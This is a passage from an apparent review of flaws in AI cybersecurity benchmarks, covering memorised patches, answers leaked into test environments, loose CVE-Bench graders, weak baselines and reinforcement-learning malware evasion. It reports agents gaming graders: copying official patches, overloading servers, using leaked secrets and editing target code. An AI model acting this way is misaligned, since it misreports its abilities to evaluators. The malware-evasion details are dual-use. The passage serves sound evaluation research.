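Researchers looked for this looser kind of recall in 2026 by comparing agents' repairs with the ones developers had published. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, used SEC-bench, a benchmark of 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Simple text comparison wouldn't work, because two patches can make the same change with different comments or error messages. The researchers therefore scored each pair of patches with a weighted sum:

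similarity = 0.3 × B + 0.3 × W + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D

B measures the overlap between short sequences of words and symbols in the two patches. W does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords. S compares the grammatical structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how data moves through it. Shen and colleagues treated a patch as likely memorised if the total exceeded 0.75.

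Three models first received only the vulnerable code and a request for a patch. On average, 11% of the patches passed the threshold. When the same models worked as agents, with the whole program, a crash report and a way to test their changes, the average rose to 25%. The share rose from 8.3% to 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 10.7% to 27.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 13.0% to 24.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

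Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the surrounding code, which may prompt the model to recall more. But similarity isn't proof of recall, because many such flaws need only a short check that a number is within bounds, and a competent programmer who understood the problem might write almost the same check in the same place. Agents with more information would be better at finding that place, so their patches would become more similar to the developers' even if they remembered nothing. The researchers validated the threshold by hand and found no false positives, but comparing two patches can confirm only that they match. The agents might also have copied the developers' patches during the test. The researchers say that web tools were off in their later experiments, but don't mention them when describing this one.

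The later experiments offer some evidence that recall did not raise the scores. The team moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the code around them, so that the published patches no longer fitted. An agent that depended on remembered patches should have done worse on these 213 tasks, but Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of them, compared with 97.3% on SEC-bench.

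The two sets contain different vulnerabilities, and a superficial repair can easily pass the crash check, so the comparison may have missed a drop. Still, it provides no evidence that remembering patches raised this score. *RustMizan* (2026) also uses altered code to test whether agents analysing flaws in Rust rely on memorised patterns, and it logs their reasoning to catch models that recall CVE numbers.

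*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports more specific signs of recall, found in a review of coding agents on the security vendor Endor Labs' own leaderboard. Some patches reproduced long comments from the published fix word for word, and others repeated its typing errors or included a CVE number that didn't appear in the task. Such details are unlikely to be coincidences. The company attributed 137 of its 182 confirmed cases of cheating to recall. It judged each case itself, and the post gives no error rate, so the total is more a reason for others to investigate than a measurement of how common recall is.

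Compagna concedes that remembering a fix isn't necessarily wrong in ordinary software work, since human developers also rely on what they have seen before. Recall inflates the score if a company wants to know how an agent would handle a new vulnerability, but it matters much less if the agent's job is to repair old, well-documented ones.

### Answers left inside the test

An evaluator can block internet access and still leave the answer where the agent can find it, as CAISI did with its configuration file. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) identified three such ways for the agent to get the answer in runs of Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

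In three runs, the agent had access to an existing fix. In the first, web search was on by default, and the agent downloaded the developers' published fix before changing any code. Its patch then passed every test. In the second, the researchers deliberately left the program's full version history in place, and the agent found an earlier change that contained the same correction. In the third, the agent could open a grader's folder that held the official patch, and it produced identical edits. Le and colleagues report that this access fault affected about 5% of cases in a complete run of their 112-task dataset.

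Closing only one of these routes may do little, because an agent without a search tool can often download the same page from the command line, and an agent without network access can still read the version history. Le and colleagues now replace the history with a single entry containing the vulnerable code, and they keep the grader's files where the agent can't read them.

Le and colleagues' second case also shows how hard it can be to say what counts as cheating. The task description called the flaw the return of an earlier bug, so the agent looked up how developers had fixed that bug. Le and colleagues accept that a human developer would have done the same. CAISI's definition of solution contamination can help decide such cases, because it covers only information beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. A developer repairing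 a new flaw can read the program's past changes but not the future change that fixes it. By this standard, an evaluator should remove the later history, but removing the earlier history too may make the task harder than the real job.

### The dispute over internet access

Le and colleagues say that benchmarks based on past bugs should disable web tools by default and enable them only to measure tool use. Otherwise, an agent that finds patches online will appear to be good at writing them.

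Lee and colleagues object that disabling search would prevent a proper evaluation of an agent's full potential. Human experts routinely look up documentation, known weaknesses and similar cases, and an attacker using an agent would be unlikely to disconnect it from the internet. Disabling search can therefore understate what the agent could do in practice, especially when a task depends on an unfamiliar program whose manual is online.

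Both positions can be right because they concern different claims. A company may want to know whether an agent could break into a server with a well-known, unpatched flaw. A real attacker could use published accounts of that flaw, so an agent that finds such an account during the test has shown a relevant ability. The same success would be misleading evidence that the agent can discover new flaws. A flag copied from a write-up is harder to defend as evidence for either claim, because a real target has no published flag.

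Some evaluators let agents search but try to filter out the answers. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that filtered out references to the flag and to known write-ups. They read transcripts by hand and found that the filter had removed everything directly related to the challenges. Filtering lets agents do ordinary research, but it works only for write-ups that the evaluator knows about or the filter can recognise. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not address training-data contamination, since all ten of their challenges had public write-ups that some of the models may have seen.

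Live competitions allow unrestricted searching with much less risk, because the solutions should not be online yet. They also let evaluators compare agents with people. In CubeCTF, one of the five competitions that Lee and colleagues entered, D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have ranked 90th among 1,059 teams. But a competition lasts only a couple of days, so evaluators can't test next year's model on the same challenges while they are still fresh. A change in score from one year to the next may therefore reflect a change in difficulty. Lee and colleagues recommend prioritizing live tests and keeping old benchmarks as a secondary measure.

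They did not report entering their search-enabled agent in the live competitions. Running it there alongside the original D-CIPHER would show how much searching helps when no answer has been published.

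## Graders that accept the wrong outcome

Automatic graders check for a sign of success, and an agent can sometimes produce that sign without solving the task or using a published answer. Flags are hard to guess: CAISI found that all 14 models in one of its analyses had tried to guess flags on Cybench from clues in the task, and that no guess had succeeded. An attack on a web application often yields no flag, so the grader checks for an effect, such as a changed database or a server that stops responding. An agent may be able to cause that effect without the skill the designers wanted to test.

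### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues require a sound evaluation to have both task validity, which links the target skill to completing the task, and outcome validity, which links completing the task to passing the grader.

Suppose an agent's task is to steal customer records through a flaw in a shop's search page. The designers forgot to change a default password, and the agent logs in with it and takes the records. The grader correctly reports a theft, but task validity has failed because the agent could succeed without exploiting the search page. The designers would have to repair the shop. If the agent instead uploads an empty file and passes because the grader checks only that a file arrived, outcome validity has failed, and the designers would have to repair the grader.

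Task validity and outcome validity also cover errors that lower a score. An impossible task lacks task validity, and a grader that rejects a correct solution lacks outcome validity.

### How grading errors change a score

If p is the share of tasks the agent really solves, the score it receives is:

measured rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

The hit rate, h, is the share of real solutions that the grader passes, and the false-positive rate, f, is the share of failed attempts that it passes. A perfect grader has h = 1 and f = 0, so the measured success rate equals the true success rate, p.

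Suppose a grader passes 95% of real solutions and 20% of failures. Four agents of different ability would score as follows:

| True rate | Real solutions passed | Failures passed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 18% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 14% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 76% | 4% | 80% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 2% | 87.5% |

The weakest agent gains the most because it has the most failures for the grader to pass by mistake. The second agent's true success rate is three times the first's, but its score is only about one and a half times as high. At a true success rate of 80%, the failures wrongly passed and the successes wrongly failed cancel out, and above that the grader understates performance.

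An evaluator who knows both error rates can recover the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

For a measured rate of 42.5%, this gives (0.425 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 30%. However, f depends on the agent as well as the grader. An agent that tries a hundred different attacks may find by accident a loophole that a more cautious agent never encounters, so an evaluator can't measure f with one agent and use it to correct another's score.

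A single overall error rate isn't enough either. Zhu and colleagues illustrate a correction with BIRD, a benchmark of database queries where they estimate that 11.65% of the reference answers are wrong. They assume that the grader's passes and failures are equally likely to be wrong, and their formula turns a measured 60% into an estimated true rate of 57.7%. If the grader instead misjudges 11.65% of both correct and incorrect answers, the formula given earlier yields 63.0%. The two corrections move the score in opposite directions, and the evaluator can't choose between them without checking a sample of verdicts by hand.

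### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers find such faults. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. The checklist has ten items on task validity, 13 on reporting, and a set of items on outcome validity that varies with the grading method.

Several items apply directly to security tests. The agent should have no access to the answers, and nothing from one task should remain when the next begins. The designers should have a program that solves every task automatically, to prove that the tasks are possible. They should also investigate odd results in trial runs, since an agent that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones may have found a shortcut. A grader that inspects the final state of a system should accept every state that a real solution could produce, and those states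 should be too complex to arise from a trivial change. The reporting items include confidence intervals and the score of an agent that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, weak answer checking inflated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. In KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors, incomplete tests inflated the reported share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could replace the tests that graded it and score 100% without completing any task.

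The KernelBench figure measures inflation in a real result, because it came from retesting programs that an AI system had already written. The SWE-Lancer figure is the most that a dishonest agent could gain, and doesn't mean that published SWE-Lancer scores were inflated.

Cybench, the only security benchmark among the ten, satisfied every applicable item on task and outcome validity but missed four on reporting: protection against contamination, plans for new tasks, statistical significance and the score of a trivial agent. CAISI still found an exposed flag in the Cybench environment it used, so a good result on the checklist doesn't rule out a leak.

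### Eight ways to pass CVE-Bench

The checklist's most detailed trial was on *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which several of the same researchers had built. The benchmark contains 40 critical vulnerabilities, all published within six weeks in 2024, in open-source web applications. Setting up each application and reproducing its flaw took 5 to 24 hours of work. Every task comes with a reference exploit, a working attack that proves the flaw is real.

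In the benchmark's "zero-day" setting, the agent receives the application's address and a list of goals. The "one-day" setting adds the short public description of the flaw. In both, the agent passes if it achieves any one of eight outcomes:

- making the website unresponsive
- reading protected files on the server
- creating a file where users shouldn't be able to
- reading a secret database table
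- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- raising an ordinary user's privileges
- making the server send a request to a forbidden address

The grader runs alongside the application and checks, for example, whether the website still responds, whether a database table has changed and when the administrator last logged in. The designers accepted all eight outcomes because a single flaw can often allow several kinds of attack, and a grader that accepted only one would reject valid solutions. But the final state shows little about how the agent reached it.

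The designers found an example in their own first results. One task concerned a flaw in a payroll system, but an agent built with AutoGPT, a general-purpose framework, got in through a different, easier flaw in the login form. With five attempts per task, AutoGPT solved more tasks without a description of the flaw than with one. Zhu and colleagues say this happened because AutoGPT found flaws that were easier than the listed ones.

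Such a pass is good evidence that the agent can break into a badly built application, but poor evidence that it can exploit the critical vulnerability in the task's title. CVE-Bench scores support both claims only if breaking into the application means exploiting that vulnerability.

### What version 2.0 changed

Other passes involved no break-in of the claimed kind. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe two checks that were too loose.

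The first applied to time-based SQL injection, in which the intruder can't see the database's answers but infers them from how long the database takes to respond. The grader searched the database's log for an instruction to pause. But an instruction can appear in the log without running, and even if it runs, the intruder may not have learned anything. Version 2.0 instead requires the agent to extract data from a particular column. This change affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

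The second check recorded that a request had reached the forbidden address, but not whether the web application had sent it, so agents could pass by contacting the address directly. The designers noticed the problem when an agent based on GPT-4o, a model they considered relatively weak at reasoning, kept passing a fairly complex task. The address now accepts requests only from the application. This change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

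Version 2.0 also repaired two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and one in which anyone could open the administrator's page without a password. Three other tasks used the same version of one application, which contained several listed flaws, so an agent could solve one task with the flaw meant for another. The designers restricted each copy to prevent this. Altogether, these repairs affected 18 of the 40 tasks, or fewer if some tasks needed more than one repair.

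### What the 33-point figure covers

The 33-point reduction in overestimation that Zhu and colleagues report for their checklist appears to be the 32.5% fall, rounded up. If so, it is the largest fall in any agent's success rate from one repair, not an average across agents or the combined effect of version 2.0. Neither written account names the agents or gives the number of attempts behind the percentage.

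The figure also can't describe the whole benchmark. Nine tasks are 22.5% of 40, so failing all nine after the repair would lower an agent's score by at most 22.5 points. The 10% fall reported for the second repair has the same problem, since three tasks are only 7.5% of 40.

If both figures are success rates on the affected tasks alone, their effect on the overall score is much smaller. A fall of 32.5 points on nine tasks lowers a 40-task score by 7.3 points, and a fall of 10 points on three tasks lowers it by 0.75. Together, the errors would have inflated the worst-affected agent's score by about eight points. This is a guess at what the designers measured, but it fits the number of tasks they changed, whereas a 33-point change in the overall score would be too large.

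Inflation may explain only part of the fall in scores. An agent might have made a time-based injection work but run out of steps before extracting the data. The old grader would have passed this attempt, and the new one fails it. The old pass was wrong only if the score is supposed to measure stealing data through a flaw rather than finding a usable one.

The effect on scores can also be smaller than the share of faulty tasks. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, in which about 5% of tasks had accepted an incorrect repair. This changed agents' scores by only about 2%.

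### CAISI's results on its own version

CAISI found the same weakness independently. It uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. When it searched the transcripts of past tests on 15 tasks, it found several in which a model had caused the required effect on the server without exploiting the intended vulnerability. CAISI calls this grader gaming, meaning that an agent scores highly without solving the intended task. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o.

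In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send the server into an endless loop, but it overloaded the server with data instead. The server stopped responding, and the grader passed the attempt. Almost any small server will fail under enough traffic, so this pass is almost no evidence of the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

Several models exploited the same loopholes in particular tasks, which suggests that the tasks were at fault more than any one model. CAISI doesn't report what share of passes were false, so readers can't use its findings to correct a score. Its search may also have missed cases. In other attempts, models edited the copy of the application's code they were given to study, apparently to weaken the real target. This never worked, because the server ran a separate copy.

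CAISI said it would adopt the changes in version 2.0. Those changes would stop agents from contacting the forbidden address directly, but the designers announced no change to the check for an unresponsive server. An evaluator who wants to exclude simple overloading may still need to prohibit it or read the transcripts.

### When the evaluator closes the loophole

An agent that took a shortcut, such as looking up the answer, might have been able to solve the task properly. An evaluator can find out by removing the shortcut and rerunning the test.

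OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports two such cases. OpenAI tests its models on 15 simulated network attacks, which it calls the Cyber Range, and counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. In two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex discovered that a logging service was exposing secrets that OpenAI hadn't meant it to see, and used them to reach the goal. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model found the intended vulnerability in one scenario and passed. In the other, it kept looking for a similar workaround and failed.

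OpenAI's final figure was 12 of 15 scenarios (80%). Leaving the second shortcut open would have raised it to 13 (87%). Counting both shortcuts as failures without retesting would have lowered it to 11 (73%) and understated what the model could do.

Repairs also make it harder to compare models tested before and after them. GPT-5.2-Codex passed a scenario called Leaked Token before OpenAI fixed an unintended vulnerability in it. GPT-5.3-Codex and then GPT-5.4 Thinking failed the repaired scenario. GPT-5.2-Codex may have been better at this attack, or it may have passed by exploiting the vulnerability that OpenAI removed. One scenario is worth 6.7 points, which is more than many of the differences between successive models that developers report on such tests.

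### Graders that miss real successes

CVE-Bench can also understate performance. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect attacks outside the eight listed outcomes, so an agent that finds a serious flaw but uses it for something else gets no credit.

*The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) reports that attacks that achieve a listed outcome can be recorded the same way as failed attacks, because the grader crashes or stalls when it inspects a system that the attack has disrupted. In one test without any AI model, Bulanek ran the designers' own reference exploit, and the grader passed it. After a small change to the system's state, of a kind that a real attack can leave behind, the grader crashed and the same exploit counted as a failure.

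This fault disadvantages stronger agents because they are more likely to disturb the application and crash the grader. A weak agent leaves the application undisturbed, so the grader runs normally and correctly records a failure. The hit rate h in the formula above therefore falls as the agent improves.

Bulanek demonstrated the fault convincingly but didn't measure its effect on any score. Some of the evidence is runs where an agent reported critical findings and the grader returned no verdict. These reports don't establish that the agent achieved one of the eight outcomes, and Bulanek describes other runs where the agent found a vulnerability but the grader was correct to fail the agent. Bulanek also runs a company that sells automated security tests, so has an interest in showing that a benchmark undervalues them.

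According to the post, from September 2026, the best published result was roughly 13%, low enough for a few lost successes to matter. But OpenAI had reported 90% seven months earlier. Since its model failed only a tenth of its attempts, grader crashes can't have lowered its score by more than ten points on the tasks OpenAI ran. Bulanek reported the faults to the benchmark's maintainers and proposed repairs. The most important one would make a crash stop the test for inspection instead of counting as a failure.

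### Programs with more than one flaw

Many security tasks are built around one known vulnerability, but real programs often contain others that the designers haven't found. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) reports that half of the programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, contained unknown flaws. Experts had written those programs by hand, and Brumley puts the cost of designing the contest at $60 million. Competitors in a later DARPA contest found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers hadn't planted.

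A grader that checks for one particular flaw will reject a valid discovery of another. Accepting any crash avoids this error but lets the agent pass every time with the easiest flaw in the program. Telling the agent where to look solves neither problem well, because finding the flaw is often the hardest part of the task.

Brumley proposes asking the agent to find every vulnerability it can and submit an input that triggers each one. The grader runs the inputs, groups those that trigger the same vulnerability, and adds any genuine new vulnerabilities to its list. It then calculates the agent's recall over the listed vulnerabilities and precision over the submissions.

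Suppose a grader's list contains one known flaw and the agent submits four inputs. Two trigger the known flaw, one triggers a new flaw and one triggers nothing. Adding the new flaw brings the list to two, both of which the agent found, so its recall is 100%. Three of the four submissions were valid, so its precision is 75%. A grader that checked only for the original flaw would have given the agent no credit for finding the new one.

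This method still overstates recall when the list is missing a flaw that neither the designers nor any agent has found. The grader also has to decide whether two crashes have the same cause. Brumley's team compares the sequence of functions the program was running at each crash, which is useful evidence but not always decisive.

Counting a crash as success can also inflate a score that is supposed to measure exploitation. Brumley's team tested models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Gemini and Kimi triggered roughly half of them, but neither managed to use any of them to run code of its choice. A grader that treated a triggered flaw as a finished exploit would have given them about 50% instead of zero. Anthropic's Mythos triggered 39 and turned 30 into full exploits, so the same grader would have inflated its score by 22 percentage points.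 The results for GPT-5.5 are less certain because Brumley gave its full-exploit rate as 68% in the talk but reported only two successes in an earlier article.

### CVE-Bench scores from 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, the best of three agents using GPT-4o solved 13% of CVE-Bench in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the one-day figure, but its results and conclusion don't.) In February 2026, OpenAI reported 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in the zero-day setting.

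The GPT-4o agents attempted all 40 tasks, and their best score counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 tasks because it had technical trouble with the other six. It averaged the success rate of single attempts over three runs. OpenAI's scoring rule was stricter, but leaving out six tasks could have raised or lowered the score. If GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all six, its score on the full benchmark would have been about 77%.

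OpenAI also used version 1.0, although version 2.0 was already available. A more persistent agent may have found more of the old version's loopholes than the GPT-4o agents did. The repairs in version 2.0 allow a rough estimate of the most these loopholes could have inflated the score. GPT-5.3-Codex solved an average of 30.6 of the 34 tasks. If it falsely passed all 18 tasks that may have needed repair, 12.6 real passes would remain, or 37%. This is still nearly three times the GPT-4o agents' score, even though their score came from the same loose graders and allowed five attempts. The estimate doesn't cover loopholes that version 2.0 left open, such as overloading a server, but most of those would have been available to the GPT-4o agents too.

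OpenAI still uses version 1.0 and the same 34 tasks. It reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored below GPT-5.3-Codex, and in April that GPT-5.5 scored slightly above previous models. Keeping the same version makes the company's own results easier to compare, but it also keeps the loose checks. Scores near 90% also leave little room to distinguish models. The three-point gap between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex is about three attempts out of 102.

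CVE-Bench is one of three tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model may have reached its "High" level of cybersecurity capability, which requires extra safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three. An inflated score would make OpenAI more cautious than necessary, but a grader that missed real successes could lead it to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

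Results on the repaired benchmark are much lower. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with openly available weights or interfaces on all 40 tasks of version 2.1. In the zero-day setting, a basic agent solved 13.0% to 18.3% of the tasks in a single attempt, depending on the model. With up to 16 attempts, an agent that revised its own instructions and tools after each failure solved 25.0% to 37.5%.

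| Model and agent | Version | Tasks | Setting | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best of three agents | Original | 40 | Zero-day | Any of 5 | 13% |
| GPT-4o, best of three agents | Original | 40 | One-day | Any of 5 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 1.0 | 34 | Zero-day | Average of 3 | 87% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 34 | Zero-day | Average of 3 | 90% |
| Kimi-K2.5, basic agent | 2.1 | 40 | Zero-day | Average of 16 | 18.3% |
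| Kimi-K2.5, self-revising agent | 2.1 | 40 | Zero-day | Any of up to 16 | 37.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, basic agent | 2.1 | 40 | One-day | Average of 16 | 26.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5, self-revising agent | 2.1 | 40 | One-day | Any of up to 16 | 45.0% |

The gap between 90% and 18.3% does not isolate the effect of the stricter graders, because the models and harnesses also differ. Harnesses matter a great deal on this benchmark. The basic Kimi-K2.5 agent solved only 20.0% of tasks in the zero-day setting with 16 attempts per task, but the same model solved 35.0% in four attempts when Fan and colleagues ran it in T-Agent, a harness in which a supervisor assigns work to several specialised agents. Measuring the effect of the repairs on a current model would require running it on both versions of the benchmark with the same tasks, harness and number of attempts.

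## Weak baselines and credit given to the wrong component

An agent can get too much credit even when the tasks are sound and the grader is correct. An agent trained to defend a network adds little if a short list of fixed rules protects the network just as well. An agent that alters malware may owe most of its success to the set of changes its designers gave it, if those changes often fool the detector whatever order they are applied in.

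Researchers need a different comparison for each of these problems. They have to compare the agent with the best simpler method to find out whether it is worth using, and with an untrained agent that has the same actions and information to find out how much it learned. An agent can do well in one comparison and badly in the other. For example, a defending agent might learn a great deal in training and still lose to a simple rule written by an expert. McFadden and colleagues found each problem, at least in part, in 44% to 50% of the papers they reviewed.

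### Agents that do nothing

The simplest control is an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested one that returned only empty answers on the airline section of τ-bench, where agents handle customers' requests. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent is supposed to refuse. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged, so it passes without applying the rules.

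The two agents may have passed different tasks, so subtracting 38% from 35% would make no sense. The GPT-4o agent may have solved anywhere from none to 56% of the tasks that require some action, depending on how many of its passes came from the 62% of tasks that the empty answers failed. Reporting its results on those tasks separately from the other 38% would show the actual figure.

Including an attacker that does nothing can inflate a network defender's average score. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2024) describes the DRL defender that won the first CAGE competition. One of the three simulated attackers it faced never acted. Such an attacker is a good test of whether a defender does harm when nothing is wrong, and the winner always got the perfect score of 0 against it. But a defender that did nothing would presumably have scored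 0 too, and the idle attacker accounted for three of the nine results averaged into the final score. The winner averaged about −2.8 over all nine results and −4.2 over the six against active attackers.

### Malware agents and random changes

Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to modify malicious Windows programs so that a machine-learning detector, which examined files without running them, would classify them as harmless. An agent could make up to ten changes to each file, chosen from a list that the researchers expected to leave the program's behaviour intact. It earned a reward of 10 if the detector classified the file as harmless and nothing otherwise.

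The researchers trained a separate agent on each of four sets of malware and tested each agent on 200 unseen files, leaving out any that the detector had misjudged before modification. As a control, they also ran an untrained policy that picked changes at random from the same list.

| Set of malware | Trained agent evaded detector | Random policy evaded detector |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed malware from VirusShare | 24% | 23% |
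| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

The trained agents' success rate averaged 16.3% and the random policy's averaged 14.8%, about nine-tenths as high. One percentage point is at most two files, so even the three-point lead on ransomware could easily be due to chance.

Training did teach the agents something. On three of the four sets, they needed fewer changes than the random policy when they succeeded (a median of 4 against 5.5 for Virut, for example). The evasion rate doesn't capture this, and how much it misses depends on how many changes the evaluator allows. If each change has the same probability q of fooling the detector, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k changes is:

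1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose each random change to a file has a 0.5% chance of evading a detector, and each change chosen by a trained agent has a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, then with a limit of ten changes per file, the random policy evades the detector on about 5% of files and the agent on about 40%. With a limit of 1,000, both succeed almost every time. These figures are only a rough guide because real changes build on one another, but a generous limit can still hide a difference in skill that would matter to an attacker who can't query the detector 1,000 times without being noticed.

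Anderson and colleagues also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, a service that checks each file with dozens of antivirus engines. For the mixed malware, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 out of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes, and to 16 after random changes. Across the four sets, the researchers were surprised to find random changes about as effective as the agents' choices. Without random changes as a control, the drop to 26 would have looked like strong evidence that the agent had learned something general about antivirus software.

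### Whether the altered malware still works

Evading detection is of little use to an attacker if the altered program no longer runs. According to the paper's abstract, the method produces functional malware, because the researchers chose changes that should preserve how a program works. But when they ran ten of the altered files in a virtual machine, only eight executed properly. If that share is typical, the evasion rate for mixed malware falls from 24% to about 19%. A sample of ten is too small to be confident of this, since the true share of working files could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

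The random policy used the same list of changes, so broken files probably inflated its evasion rate too, which casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparison between them. Anderson and colleagues describe earlier research on malicious PDFs in which the attackers ran each altered file in a sandbox and compared its behaviour with the original's. This takes a lot of computing time, but it ensures that an evasion counts only if the file still does what the original did.

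The same paper shows how a detector can get undeserved credit. The researchers retrained their detector on 1,543 evasive ransomware files, and the agent's success on new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. They then noticed that their editing software left distinctive traces in the files it changed. The retrained detector may have learned to recognise those traces, in which case it would offer little protection against an attacker with different software. The agent had also trained only against the old detector, and might have done better if it could have adapted to the new one.

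### The AutoRobust experiment

McFadden and colleagues used AutoRobust to separate the effect of training from the effect of the designers' choices. In this environment, the agent edits a record of what a program did, so its edits can't stop the program from running. The agent earns rewards for lowering the detector's estimated probability that the record came from malware.

The experiment compared policies trained with access to the detector's internal state, policies trained without it (which is closer to a real attacker's position), and random policies. Each kind had 20 runs, with 20 evaluation attempts per run.

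The random policies already performed well. McFadden and colleagues conclude that the available actions alone account for a large part of the overall performance. This is plausible because the designers built some actions to insert entries from the records of harmless programs, so even a random choice can make a record look more benign.

The trained policies could do better than the random ones, but access to the detector's internal state didn't guarantee an advantage. Extra information helps only if the agent learns to use it, and these agents trained for 50,000 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the web-testing agent Link. Longer training might have widened their lead. The 1,000-step limit on each attempt may also have helped the random policies catch up. The experiment is good evidence that an AutoRobust score needs a random control, but weaker evidence that learning helps little in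 this environment.

The results can't be converted into evasion rates either, because McFadden and colleagues plot the mean malware score, and a record evades the detector only if its own score falls below 0.5. A mean of 0.7 could come from ten records that all score 0.7, in which case none evades, or from five at 0.45 and five at 0.95, in which case half do. The team rebuilt the environment with public data, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much the choice of actions contributed to the scores in the original AutoRobust paper.

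### What a claimed evasion rate includes

With two controls, a researcher can split an evasion rate into three parts:

trained rate = unaltered rate + (random rate − unaltered rate) + (trained rate − random rate)

The unaltered rate is the share of malicious files that the detector misses before anyone changes them. Suppose a paper claims that its agent evades a detector 60% of the time. If the detector already misses 10% of the files, and random changes raise this to 45%, 10 points come from the detector's existing mistakes, 35 from the changes the designers made available, and 15 from training. Anderson and colleagues' test on mixed malware had an unaltered rate of zero because they had excluded files the detector already missed. The available changes contributed 23 of the 24 points, and training contributed one.

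The 60% in the invented example may still be a fair measure of how weak the detector is. A high success rate for the random baseline is even worse for the company that relies on the detector, because an attacker then doesn't need a trained agent. The figure is inflated only as a measure of what the agent learned, or of how much more dangerous such agents make an attacker.

### Learned defenders and simple rules

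Network defence offers a clearer test of whether DRL beats simpler methods, because researchers can run both in the same simulator. *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) compares them in the third CAGE competition, where 18 drones provide a communication network after a disaster. Malware hidden in the drones can activate at any time, spread to neighbours and disrupt messages. A defending agent on each drone tries to contain it, and the team generally loses a point for each message blocked, intercepted or undeliverable.

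The scores run from −9,000 to 0, but neither end is a useful reference point. Agents that did nothing averaged −8,292.1. With the malware switched off altogether, the average was still −355.3, because drones sometimes drift out of range of one another. The share of the avoidable losses that a defender prevents is therefore:

share prevented = (score + 8,292.1) / (8,292.1 − 355.3)

The table applies this formula to the published averages, each from 1,000 simulated episodes. The DRL agents used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm.

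| Defender | Average score | Avoidable losses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −8,292.1 | 0% |
| Rule: always try to retake a random drone | −8,309.7 | −0.2% |
| Rule: block a suspicious neighbour, otherwise clean own drone | −8,312.2 | −0.3% |
| Rule: retake a suspicious neighbour, otherwise clean own drone | −8,087.4 | 2.6% |
| Rule: always clean own drone | −7,396.8 | 11.3% |
| PPO | −7,617.8 | 8.5% |
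| PPO with messages between drones | −6,745.3 | 19.5% |
| Expert-written rules | −1,577.7 | 84.6% |
| 7 expert-written and 11 learned agents | −1,487.9 | 85.7% |

Plain PPO scores 1,382 points above the theoretical minimum of −9,000, but agents that do nothing score 708 points above it. PPO also scored lower than a rule that takes the same action at every step.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of rule, though. All four simple rules came with the competition's code, and PPO beat three of them. A researcher who had picked one of those three as the baseline could have reported that deep reinforcement learning outperforms a rule-based defender. Though accurate for the chosen rule, that claim would have been misleading about rules in general.

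The expert-written defenders did far better than any of these. Under their rules, each healthy drone regularly broadcasts a signal. If a drone goes silent, its neighbours treat it as infected, warn the others and try to repair it. These rules might do much worse elsewhere because specialists designed them for this competition, but the learned agents were also tailored to it, since they had trained in the same simulator.

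### Equal information for every method

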